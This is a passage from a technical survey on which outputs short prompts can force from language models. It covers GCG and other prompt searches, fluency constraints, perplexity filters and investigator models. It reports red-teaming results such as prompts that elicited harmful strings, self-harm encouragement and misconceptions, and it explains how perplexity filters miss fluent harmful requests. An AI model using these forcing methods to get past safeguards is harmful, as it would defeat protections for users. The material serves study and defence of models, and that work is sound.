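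Other constraints apply to the full ranking of the vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) counts how many orderings an output layer permits. A random layer with seven tokens and three entries in $h$ permits 352 of 5,040. The example with "Tuesday" permits 12 of 24, and the missing ones include all six that put "Tuesday" first. In real models the permitted share is tiny. Pythia-70M, with 50,304 tokens and 512 entries in $h$, permits fewer than $10^{4815}$ of roughly $10^{214665}$ orderings. Even a permitted ordering may never occur, because the rest of the network may never produce the $h$ it needs.

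Someone who reads only the generated text would hardly notice these exclusions, because the excluded orderings differ from the permitted ones mostly among low-ranked tokens, and decoding depends on the top-ranked ones.

### Tokens that the model rarely saw in training

Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", appear rarely or never in the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding them. Training lowers the score of every token except the correct next one, so tokens that are never correct end up with similar output vectors. In models with a separate set of input vectors, the input vectors of unseen tokens also stay unusually short.

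Land and Bartolo used these signs to pick the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary. They then tested each token with repetitive prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token with high probability, and counted the token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 of 993 tested | 0.02% |
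| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 of 999 tested | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 tested | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 tested | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 tested | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX does well, probably because its developers built the vocabulary from the dataset they trained it on. For Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5 32B, more than half of the tested tokens failed, so there may well be other failing tokens outside the 2% that were tested. Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of another model, OLMo, and found 191 tokens that failed, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

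These lists rest on a few failed prompts, so they are not outer estimates. According to Grivas and colleagues, GPT-2's output layer allows every token to rank first, so each of the 67 tokens in the table should have a final vector that ranks it first. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that freely chosen input vectors could produce that final vector, within the limits that the last normalization imposes. Whether any typed prompt can do so is unknown, and finding out would take a much more thorough search than a handful of repetitive prompts.

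Land and Bartolo also found tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text, including over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's vocabulary. These limit the controller directly, because nobody can type them into a prompt.

Even a proof that all these tokens are unreachable would exclude few texts that anyone cares about. If Llama 3 8B could never emit any of its 556 confirmed tokens, about 65% of all 100-token sequences would be unaffected, whereas the counting bound for short prompts rules out nearly all 100-token sequences. Vocabularies of this type also contain the smaller pieces that make up longer tokens, so a model that never emits " RandomRedditor" as one token may still be able to write it in several.

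## Searching for a short prompt that forces a chosen next token

Showing that a token is reachable requires finding one prompt that produces it, and there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts. Bhargava and colleagues use one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for prompts of four to ten. Both methods aim to raise the probability of the target token. When a prompt makes the target the most likely next token, they add that target to the inner estimate of the reachable set.

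### Building a prompt backwards

The method for short prompts is greedy back-generation. If the imposed text is "The cart rolled down the" and the target is "Tuesday", the algorithm tries each token in the vocabulary in front of the imposed text and records the probability the model gives to "Tuesday" as the next token. It keeps the token that gives the highest probability, then repeats the search in front of that token, building the prompt from its last token to its first.

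With Falcon's vocabulary, each added token takes 65,536 runs of the model. The search tries every one-token prompt. For two-token prompts, it tries only the pairs that end in the token already chosen, which are 65,536 of the 4.3 billion possible pairs.

The algorithm can miss a prompt that works. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the target's probability is 0.1 when the prompt is A, 0.3 when it is B and 0.05 when it is C. The algorithm keeps B and then tries AB, BB and CB. If CA is the only prompt that works, the algorithm never tests it, because A alone gave the target a lower probability than B did.

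### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

For longer prompts, Bhargava and colleagues use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks. GCG starts with a random prompt of the full length and improves it by swapping one token at a time. A ten-token Falcon prompt has 655,350 possible single-token swaps, too many to test in every round, so GCG first estimates which ones are promising.

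The estimate uses the gradient, which describes how the target's log-probability changes when the embedding at a given position moves slightly. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$ and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$\log p(y \mid \text{after swap}) - \log p(y \mid \text{before}) \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \log p(y).$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every token at every position. Bhargava and colleagues shortlist the 128 replacements with the best estimates at each position, draw 768 swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting prompt, and keep the best prompt. They repeat this for 34 rounds, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

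The formula is accurate only for tiny movements, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a swap between distant embeddings. *ADAPT* (2026) tested it in searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. The estimate ranked certain common tokens highly more often than chance would explain, and it consistently gave low scores to others that would have improved the prompt. A token that never makes the shortlist can't enter the prompt, so GCG may keep missing the same kinds of prompt however long it runs.

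GCG has another problem with very short prompts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find texts that get extreme scores from reward models, which rate chatbot replies. The original algorithm tended to get stuck in loops on sequences of two to five tokens. Bhargava and colleagues also found that back-generation usually did better than GCG for prompts of up to three tokens, but they used GCG at four, so loops may have caused some of the failures at that length.

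### The Wikitext experiments

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and first checked whether the model already chose the target token without a prompt. If it did not, they searched for a prompt that would make it do so, trying lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens in turn and stopping at the first success. The table gives the share of targets reached for each of the three kinds of target introduced earlier.

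| Target | Control tokens allowed | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 0 | 42.08% | 40.34% | 43.8% |
| True next token | 10 | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | 10 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Uniformly random token | 10 | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

For the true next token, the two smaller models were tested on 5,000 pairs each and Falcon-40b on 500. Falcon-40b failed on only 15 pairs, too few to tell whether it is harder to control than Falcon-7b.

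The 97% figures include many pairs that needed no control. Excluding those, the searches solved about 95% of the remaining pairs for Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, and 98% for Llama-7b. These rates are still high, but the true next word is an easy target because it fits the passage and the model often already ranks it near the top.

The result for random tokens is better evidence of how far a prompt can push a model, because most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense after a given passage, and many are fragments of words. Ten control tokens were still enough to make 286 of 616 random targets the most likely next token. The search found no prompt that worked for the other 330.

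### How the failure rate falls with prompt length

For the true next token, Falcon-7b's failure rate $\epsilon$ fell from 57.9% without a prompt to 2.84% with ten tokens. On a plot of $\log \epsilon$ against the maximum length $k$, the points lie roughly on a straight line, so each additional token solves about the same share of the pairs that are left:

$$\epsilon(k) \approx \epsilon(0)\, e^{-\lambda k}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{1}{10} \ln \frac{0.579}{0.0284} \approx 0.30.$$

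This is 26% of the remaining pairs per token. The same calculation gives 31% for Llama-7b and 25% for Falcon-40b. For uniformly random targets on Falcon-7b, the average is only about 6% per token.

Bhargava and colleagues found a similar trend for the 75 most likely tokens and asked whether it continues outside the range they tested. If it did, Falcon-7b would need a prompt of about 21 tokens to reduce the failure rate for true next words to one in a thousand. But no theory predicts an exponential decline, and the search procedure could produce one even if longer prompts were no more powerful than short ones. Every unsolved pair gets a new search at each length, so if each new search solved a quarter of the remaining pairs by luck, the failure rate would fall exponentially. Giving every pair the same number of searches at every length would separate the effect of prompt length from that of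 repeated searching.

The growing number of possible prompts biases the curve in the other direction. A fixed number of tests covers a much smaller share of ten-token prompts than of two-token prompts, so the search probably misses more successful prompts at ten. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, suggest that this may explain why several groups, including Bhargava and colleagues, reported good results with short prompts. They trained small models on sequences of zeros and ones, for which they could try every prompt of up to 15 tokens. As they raised the maximum length, the best prompt sometimes stayed short and then suddenly became longer, so someone who stopped too early would have concluded that extra length didn't help. Their prompts had to make the model predict a whole class of sequences well rather than force one token, but a search on a large model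 could be misled in the same way.

The experiments also show why a good prompt can look strange. One model learned to predict tosses of coins that came up heads either 20% or 70% of the time, with both kinds equally common. To make it predict a 70% coin, a prompt of ten heads works better than one of seven heads and three tails. Ten heads make the odds in favour of the 70% coin about 276,000 to 1, compared with about 339 to 1 for the mixed sequence, even though a 70% coin produces ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time. The best prompt depends on which alternatives the model has to rule out, and these come from its training data. A search limited to prompts that resemble the desired output may therefore miss the best ones.

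### Why unlikely targets don't always need long prompts

Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a target's initial loss, the negative logarithm of its probability without a prompt, is a poor predictor of the prompt length needed to force it. For the true next words, the correlation between initial loss and the number of control tokens needed was about 0.7. But this includes the roughly 40% of pairs that needed no prompt because the target already ranked first, and those targets tend to have a low loss. Among the pairs that did need a prompt, initial losses overlapped even when the prompt lengths were quite different. For random targets, the initial rank was not much use as a predictor either.

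The only clear pattern was that targets with a sufficiently low initial loss never needed a long prompt. An unlikely target might need a long prompt or a short one.

A likely explanation is that the initial probability measures how far the target trails other tokens, while the length of the prompt depends on whether a few tokens can make the target much more likely. "Tuesday" is very unlikely after "The cart rolled down the", but many common words, such as "Monday", make it more likely. A fragment from the middle of a rare chemical name may start with the same probability but have no common words that raise it. Tokens that hardly ever appeared in training probably account for few of the failures. In the five models listed earlier from Land and Bartolo's tests, confirmed cases of such tokens made up at most 1.6% of the vocabulary, whereas the search failed on 54% of random targets.

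### What a failed search says about reachability

GCG tests at most 26,112 prompts in 34 rounds of 768 candidates. Bhargava and colleagues tried up to about 300,000 prompts on each Falcon pair they failed to solve, including the earlier searches at shorter lengths. If one in every million ten-token prompts worked, there would be about $10^{42}$ working prompts, but 26,112 random tries would still miss all of them 97% of the time. GCG should do better than random guessing, but nobody knows by how much on these pairs.

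The true share of random targets that ten tokens can't reach could therefore be far below the measured 54%. Only the exhaustive search over single tokens can rule a target out, and only if the experimenter checks which token ranks first after every prompt.

This check has to be added because both algorithms maximize the target's probability and ignore its rank. One prompt might give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.40 and "hill" 0.45. Another might give "Tuesday" 0.30 and every other token less than 0.20. Only the second prompt makes "Tuesday" the greedy choice, but the algorithms score the first higher. The published version of GCG also replaces the current prompt with the best candidate from each round, even if that candidate is worse, so the final prompt may not be the best one found. Recording every prompt that puts the target first would avoid both problems with almost no extra computation.

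Failures are easier to interpret if the same search is also run on targets known to be reachable. One could place a random ten-token prompt before each passage, record the token the model produces, and then run the search for that token without using the original prompt. Any failure would be due to the search, because a working prompt exists. A low failure rate on this test would make failures on other targets stronger evidence that those targets are unreachable, although targets chosen this way are probably easier than average. *Claudini* (2026) reports that existing searches did poorly at finding 15-token prompts that force ten random tokens, even though an instruction to repeat the tokens can do this, and that newly developed searches did much better.

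Failed searches are also worth repeating from new random starting prompts. If many then succeed, the original failures were mostly bad luck. If several different methods all fail, the target is more likely to be unreachable, but methods that rely on the same gradient estimate can miss the same prompts. *TROPT* (2026), a framework that compares 14 search methods with equal compute, includes some that use no gradients, such as random search, and others that sample candidate tokens from a language model.

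### Small details that change the result

Search algorithms work on token numbers, so a prompt they find must be converted to text before a person can type it. When the tokenizer splits that text again, it may merge two neighbouring fragments into one token, and the model then receives a prompt that nobody tested. When *TROPT* runs GCG, it filters out candidates whose tokens change in this conversion. The filter matters because found prompts tend to stop working after small changes. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that, in experiments on chat models, removing a single token from working prompts reduced their success rate to below 20%, and removing punctuation reduced it to below 3%.

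Many of the prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found contain special tokens, such as the marker for an unknown word. A developer with direct access to the model can insert these, but someone typing into a chat window often can't, so the reported success rates apply to a controller with more freedom than an ordinary user. TROPT's comparison excludes both special tokens and characters outside the basic English set.

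Rounding can decide which token scores highest. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Scores of 20.03 and 20.06 would both become 20, and the software would have to break the tie, often by taking the token with the lower ID. Close scores are a problem even when they don't round to the same value, because running the model on other hardware or in a different batch can change their last digits. A prompt that puts the target ahead by a tiny margin may fail when someone else tries it. Experimenters can guard against this by requiring a minimum lead over the runner-up.

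The small number of starting texts is another weakness of the results for the 75 most likely tokens. Falcon-40b's ten texts should give 750 pairs, but no whole number of successes out of 750 gives the reported 85.714%. Seven texts would give 525 pairs, and 450 successes out of 525 is 85.714%, so the figure may be based on only seven texts.

### From one token to a sentence

Several groups have searched for prompts that force more than one token. The same algorithms work if they maximize the probability of the whole target sequence.

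Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, also started from Wikitext. They gave Pythia-6.9B passages of 35 to 80 words and punctuation marks, recorded how it continued them, and used GCG to search for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts, which forced an average of 8.4 tokens each. Prompts of fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough, which fits the earlier counting argument. The experiment doesn't give a success rate, because they discarded the failures and computing time limited the size of the collection.

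The length of a prompt found by search is only an upper limit on the length needed. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73% of their prompts without changing the continuation. The last token was the hardest to remove or replace, and it usually had a natural connection to the first word of the output. The controller chooses that last token in their setup, but in the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues it is part of the imposed text, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

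Cherepanova and Zou report success rates for models with chat training. For each target sentence, they ran up to 1,000 rounds of GCG to search for a 20-token prompt that would make the model write that sentence under greedy decoding. The table shows how often the reply contained the exact target, for 200 targets of each kind.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | First sentences of emails |
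|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Success rates were much lower for longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna and 71% on the smaller LLaMA model, but beyond 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Increasing the prompt from 20 to 30 control tokens raised success on the smaller LLaMA model from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. Some sentences that failed at 20 tokens were therefore reachable with a somewhat longer prompt, and had failed because of the length limit or the search.

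Requiring an exact match also counts near misses as failures. One failed prompt was meant to produce a sentence about a Russian pop group's second and final album. The model wrote almost the same sentence but named a different band.

Forcing a fixed opening has harmless uses. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) adapts GCG to find text that, placed after a paper's abstract, makes a language model begin its review with a chosen watermark. An editor who sees the watermark can suspect that a model wrote the review. The control tokens sit between two imposed texts, the abstract and the reviewer's request.

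### Few tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Wikitext experiment on a recent instruction-tuned or reasoning model. The figures for Falcon and the first Llama models therefore remain the main measurements of how often a short prompt can force a chosen next token, and they may not hold for current models. Chat training could make a model easier to control by teaching it to follow instructions, or harder to control by teaching it to ignore nonsense. Cherepanova and Zou's results fit either possibility. They found Vicuna much easier to steer than LLaMA2-Chat, and suggest that its extensive training to be helpful may be the reason.

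*Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested prompts unrelated to the task on four models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Gibberish prompts could raise or lower the share of correct answers at least as well as coherent ones, but they failed to make the models always choose option A. The paper concludes that an output this specific strictly requires a coherent prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because it is based only on the gibberish prompts that the researchers tried. The task is also harder than the one in the Wikitext experiments, because a single prompt has to work for many questions.

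Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they often fail to follow instructions about how to write it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) examines such instructions. For Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, it locates the first token that broke the instruction and compares the probabilities at that point with and without the instruction. Even in these failures, the instruction had made compliant tokens more likely. Greedy reachability measures only whether the target is the most likely token, so it does not distinguish an instruction that almost worked from one that had no effect.

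The models mainly had difficulty starting a compliant chain of thought. When the researchers wrote up to 64 compliant tokens at the beginning, the models could continue in the same way. A prompt that forces only those opening tokens might therefore control much of the reasoning that follows. Searching for such prompts would be a natural next experiment, because the target is short enough that existing methods would have a reasonable chance of reaching it.

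## Requiring the prompt to read as natural text

Search algorithms such as GCG mostly return gibberish prompts, which customers don't write and filters can often detect. For many products, the question is therefore which outputs a prompt that reads like ordinary text can produce. Soatto and colleagues considered only "meaningful" sentences for a related reason, but nobody can check a sentence against everything on the Internet. Measuring the probability a language model assigns to a prompt is much easier.

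### A limit on surprisal

Take a reference language model, which may be the model under study or another one, and let $q(u)$ be the probability it gives to the prompt $u$. The prompt's surprisal is $-\log_2 q(u)$ bits. A token with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds 10. If the prompt may average at most $b$ bits per token, the fluency-constrained reachable set is

$$\mathcal{R}_y^{k,b}(x_0) = \{\, G_r(u + x_0) : |u| \le k,\; -\log_2 q(u) \le b\,|u| \,\}.$$

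Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. A limit of 3 bits per token is therefore a perplexity limit of 8. The condition could also be that a human reader or a judge model rates the prompt as natural.

Any requirement that the prompt read as natural text only shrinks the set of allowed prompts, so a target that no prompt can reach remains unreachable under it.

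Limiting surprisal to 3 bits per token rules out nearly every prompt. A ten-token prompt can then have a total surprisal of at most 30 bits, which means a probability of at least $2^{-30}$. Because the probabilities of all ten-token prompts add up to one, at most $2^{30}$ of them, about a billion, can meet this limit. Without it, each token is a free choice from 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so there are about $2^{156}$ possible prompts.

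If prompts must read as natural text, those of up to ten tokens can reach fewer than half of the 2.5 billion two-token outputs and at most about one in 100,000 three-token outputs. Without this limit, a counting argument rules out no output that is as short as the prompt. Under the limit, producing an arbitrary string takes at least five prompt tokens per output token. Putting "Repeat after me:" in front of a random string doesn't help, because the string makes the prompt far too surprising to pass as natural text.

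Counting, however, gives no reason to think that natural prompts cannot produce ordinary sentences. A sentence that averages 3 bits per token contains no more information than a natural prompt of the same length, and an instruction to repeat the sentence also reads naturally.

### What a fluency penalty trades away

Most searches for natural prompts don't set a hard limit. They add a penalty to the target loss and minimize

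$$L(u) = -\log_2 p(y \mid u + x_0) \;-\; w \log_2 q(u),$$

where $p$ is the model under study and the weight $w$ sets the price of each bit of surprisal. At $w = 0$ the search ignores fluency. A large weight favours a predictable prompt even if it hardly makes the target more likely.

Suppose a search has three ten-token prompts to choose from (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Surprisal | Target's probability | Target loss |
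|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 bits | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| Awkward | 80 bits | 0.45 | 1.15 bits |
| Gibberish | 120 bits | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |

The search selects the plain prompt if $w$ is above about 0.02 and the gibberish if it is below, so no weight makes it select the awkward prompt. But if the limit is 100 bits and a probability of 0.45 is enough to put the target first, the awkward prompt shows that the target is reachable. A failed search with a penalty is therefore even weaker evidence of unreachability than a failed search without one. As with GCG, it helps to record every candidate that qualifies.

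### Measured losses

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced FluentPrompt and tested it on GPT-2 large. The method searches for a single prompt that helps the model classify many texts. It adjusts the prompt's embeddings by gradient descent with added noise, moves each one to the nearest real token after every step, and penalizes surprisal. The table shows average results for ten-token prompts, with surprisal converted to bits assuming the paper uses natural logarithms.

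| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Bits per token without | Bits per token with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 20.7 | 15.1 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 21.7 | 14.6 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks. Narrowing the set of prompts can't improve the best one in it, so the penalty must have helped in some other way. It may have kept the search from getting stuck, or steered it to prompts that worked better on new texts. The penalized prompts were hardly fluent. For comparison, tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would average at least 15.6 bits each.

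Some of the five-token prompts were much more readable. For film reviews, a fragment naming Kubrick and "The Shining" had a perplexity of 13 and an accuracy of 87.5%, while a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million had an accuracy of 87.6%. On news topics, a prompt with a perplexity of 281 had an accuracy of 71.1%, and one with a perplexity of 2.4 had an accuracy of 65.0%.

Forcing exact outputs seems more sensitive to restrictions on the prompt. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that make a model write the name of each of the 100 US senators. The prompt could not share any tokens with the name, which ruled out copying. One version of the search had no other restriction, and a second allowed only lowercase tokens because many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalized words.

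| Model and search algorithm | Any token | Lowercase only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ARCA (their algorithm) | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-2, AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% |
| GPT-J, ARCA | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-J, AutoPrompt | 50% | 26% |

On GPT-2, the lowercase restriction lowered one algorithm's success rate by 17 percentage points and the other's by 28. The reachable set was the same for both, so part of the drop must come from the search. Lowercase text is also a crude stand-in for natural text. Jones and colleagues used a perplexity penalty only to find readable examples and did not measure how much it lowered the success rate.

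### Unreadable prompts with readable equivalents

A gibberish prompt can have almost the same effect on a model's replies as a readable one. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions and had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. For each instruction, they used GCG to search for another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They compared prompts by the KL divergence between their distributions of replies, which is zero if the prompts have exactly the same effect.

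For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the replies alone, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This reads much better, but its divergence was 19.4. The gibberish prompt kept the request for two ways, which GPT-4's version dropped.

Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse. The penalized search beat the ordinary one on only 30% of the instructions. (The paper prints the penalty with the wrong sign, which would reward unlikely prompts.) The worse result doesn't show that natural prompts can't match as well, because the original instruction is itself a natural prompt with a divergence of zero. The penalized search didn't find this perfect match, although the original instruction wasn't always the length the search had fixed.

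Melamed and colleagues also tried removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, leaving only those common in English. This made no significant difference, which fits the counting argument, since it removes less than one bit of choice per token. The effect of a restriction can depend more on which tokens it removes than on how many. The lowercase rule for senators' names probably left a large part of the vocabulary too, but it removed the capitalized titles and names that often appear near a senator's name.

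Many of these prompts also worked on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4 judged the replies and gave its top rating for 75 of the 100 unreadable prompts on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 itself and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from such strings. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted special characters, and then swapped tokens to make two small models more likely to translate the result back into the original. Other models then answered plain-English questions about the passage.

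| Form of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, before the search | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural string found by the search | 80% | 54% |

These are averages over five models that the search did not use, including GPT-4o. The shuffled passages show how much a model can get from leftover keywords. The search recovered at least about half of what shuffling had lost, so the strings convey relations between words as well as the words themselves.

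How models process unreadable prompts is less clear. Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. Melamed and colleagues expected a similar result but found the opposite. Replacing a single token with the marker for an unknown word usually changed the replies more for an unreadable prompt than for a natural one. The difference may come from how the two groups made their strings, since Duan's group started from the passage's own words and added noise, or the marker itself may be disruptive. Sensitivity to word order also varies between models. Shuffling the tokens nearly always did less damage to the unreadable prompt than to the natural one on the Pythia models, but usually did more on Mistral.

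Melamed's group started with natural prompts and found unreadable prompts equivalent to them. Banning those unreadable prompts doesn't make any output unreachable, because the natural originals still work. A ban makes outputs unreachable only if some gibberish prompts have no natural equivalent. To find out how common such prompts are, researchers would have to work in the other direction, starting with gibberish that forces a target output and looking for natural prompts that do the same.

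### Models trained to write the prompts

An investigator model is a language model trained to write prompts that elicit a given output from another model. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first collected ordinary prompts and recorded how the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, continued them. They trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the continuation. Then they had it write several prompts for each new output and trained it to favor those that made the output more likely.

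The objective rewards success, variety and fluency:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid u)\right] + \beta_1 H(\text{investigator}) - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(u)\right].$$

The last term is the fluency penalty, and the entropy $H$ rewards variety. With both weights at 1, the ideal investigator would produce each prompt with the probability, under the target model, that it came before the target text.

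Early training often led the investigator to write "repeat after me" prompts. To find other strategies, Li and colleagues trained further versions with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions were likely to write. To elicit the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", for example, a later version wrote the start of a quotation attributed to J. K. Rowling for the model to finish.

For 98.8% of 574 harmful test strings, at least one of 25 natural-language prompts of up to 128 tokens made Llama-3.1 8B produce the exact string under greedy decoding. This supports the expectation that natural prompts can reach most natural sentences, though some of the prompts probably contained the target. The paper also reports 57% for GCG but notes that this figure comes from a different model and test split. An unconstrained search can use natural prompts too, so if an investigator limited to natural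 prompts does better on the same model at the same maximum length, the unconstrained search has missed prompts that work.

For broader behaviours, a judge model decided whether a reply met a written criterion. For 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions, at least one of 25 prompts got the model to support the misconception. This figure does not measure how often users would see such replies. The model being tested also served as the judge. In one success listed in the paper, the model continued a first-person story about turning into a vampire. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although most readers would call it fiction.

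### Putting a lower bound on how often a prompt works

Searching for rare behaviours is hard because nearly every attempt scores zero. If a prompt elicits a behaviour once in a million replies, a sample of 1,000 replies will almost certainly contain no examples of it, so the search can't distinguish this prompt from one that elicits it once in a billion.

In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, introduced the propensity bound to guide such searches. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's replies meet a criterion. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that it uses samples from a separate proposal model to give the search a smoother reward. The standard way to derive a bound of this kind is Jensen's inequality. Let $s(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well reply $y$ meets the criterion,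 and $\pi$ the proposal model. Then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid u)}[s(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log s(y) + \log p(y \mid u) - \log \pi(y)\right].$$

If the proposal model always writes the same reply, which fully meets the criterion, and the model under study gives that reply a probability of one in a million, the bound is exactly one in a million. If a new prompt raises this to two in a million, a search can detect the increase and continue from there. A high bound means that the prompt elicits the behaviour at least that often, apart from sampling error, but the behaviour may be common even when the bound is low, because the proposal model may have missed the replies that matter.

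Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. As Schwettmann points out, these methods don't show how likely such situations are in real use.

Ordinary prompts can also elicit unexpected outputs from more recent models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Qwen3.6 models, each elicited by a single user message. The catalogue is an inner estimate, so it may not include every such pattern. In one pattern, a model answered an English ethics question in Russian. Some patterns appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. A 1% pattern isn't reachable if the threshold $\theta$ is one half, but a company whose users often send such messages would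 still see it regularly.

### When a perplexity filter enforces the limit

A perplexity filter rejects text whose surprisal under a reference model is above a threshold. If the filter checks everything an attacker can write, and uses the same reference model and threshold as the analysis, the outputs the attacker can reach are exactly the constrained reachable set. Text that enters the prompt another way, such as through a retrieved document, may not be checked. A filter that averages surprisal over a whole message also allows different prompts than one that checks each short stretch separately.

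Fluency doesn't indicate intent, so a harmful request in plain English easily passes a perplexity filter. Li's group succeeded with natural prompts, which shows that attackers don't need gibberish. A perplexity filter is still useful alongside one that checks for harmful content. It would reject an unreadable version of a request that the content filter might miss, and the content filter has a better chance of catching the readable version that gets through.

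Honest users also write surprising text. They paste error logs, part numbers and tables, misspell words, and mix languages. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a gibberish attack, and a filter catches every attack but also rejects 1% of honest messages. It then rejects about 100 honest messages for each attack. Melamed and colleagues list perplexity filters among the possible defences but don't test one, so they report no false-rejection rate. Jones and colleagues warn that false positives from filters in general can disproportionately affect particular groups. With a perplexity filter, these would probably include people who write in dialects or languages that are rare in the reference model's training data.

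### Judging whether a prompt is natural

A prompt can have low perplexity and still be hard to read. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the news-topic prompt with a perplexity of 2.4 was "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero", part of a web address. GPT-2 predicts this text well, but hardly anyone would call it a natural instruction.

Perplexities from different models aren't comparable either, partly because tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models give a prompt a total surprisal of 60 bits. If one splits it into 15 tokens and the other into 20, the averages are 4 and 3 bits per token, and a limit of 3 bits excludes the prompt under the first model but not under the second. Surprisal per character avoids the tokenization problem. Penalty weights are just as hard to compare, because Jones's group penalizes the average surprisal per token and Melamed's group penalizes the total. For a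 ten-token prompt, a weight of 0.05 on the total is equivalent to 0.5 on the average.

A model can judge naturalness more broadly, but a search that optimizes against a judge tends to exploit its mistakes. Jones and colleagues left neural toxicity classifiers out of their search objective because the search found texts that the classifiers mislabeled. Chowdhury and colleagues had a similar problem with a self-harm judge, which at first counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They had people review the search results and revised the judge's criteria until its verdicts matched the reviewers'. A naturalness judge needs the same checks, and the final assessment should use a separate judge that played no part in the search. Jones's group did this for perplexity by scoring prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-J with a version of GPT-3. The prompts for GPT-J, the larger of the two, were more natural,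 although nothing in the search objective required this.

Another standard is whether a prompt resembles the messages users actually send. A prompt can be fluent and still be something that almost no user would send, and only data on actual use can show the difference. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized patterns from user chats, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Resemblance to real messages is a sensible standard for estimating what customers will encounter, but it is too strict for attackers, who can send any text the filter accepts.

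## Estimating a reachable set by sampling, with an error bound

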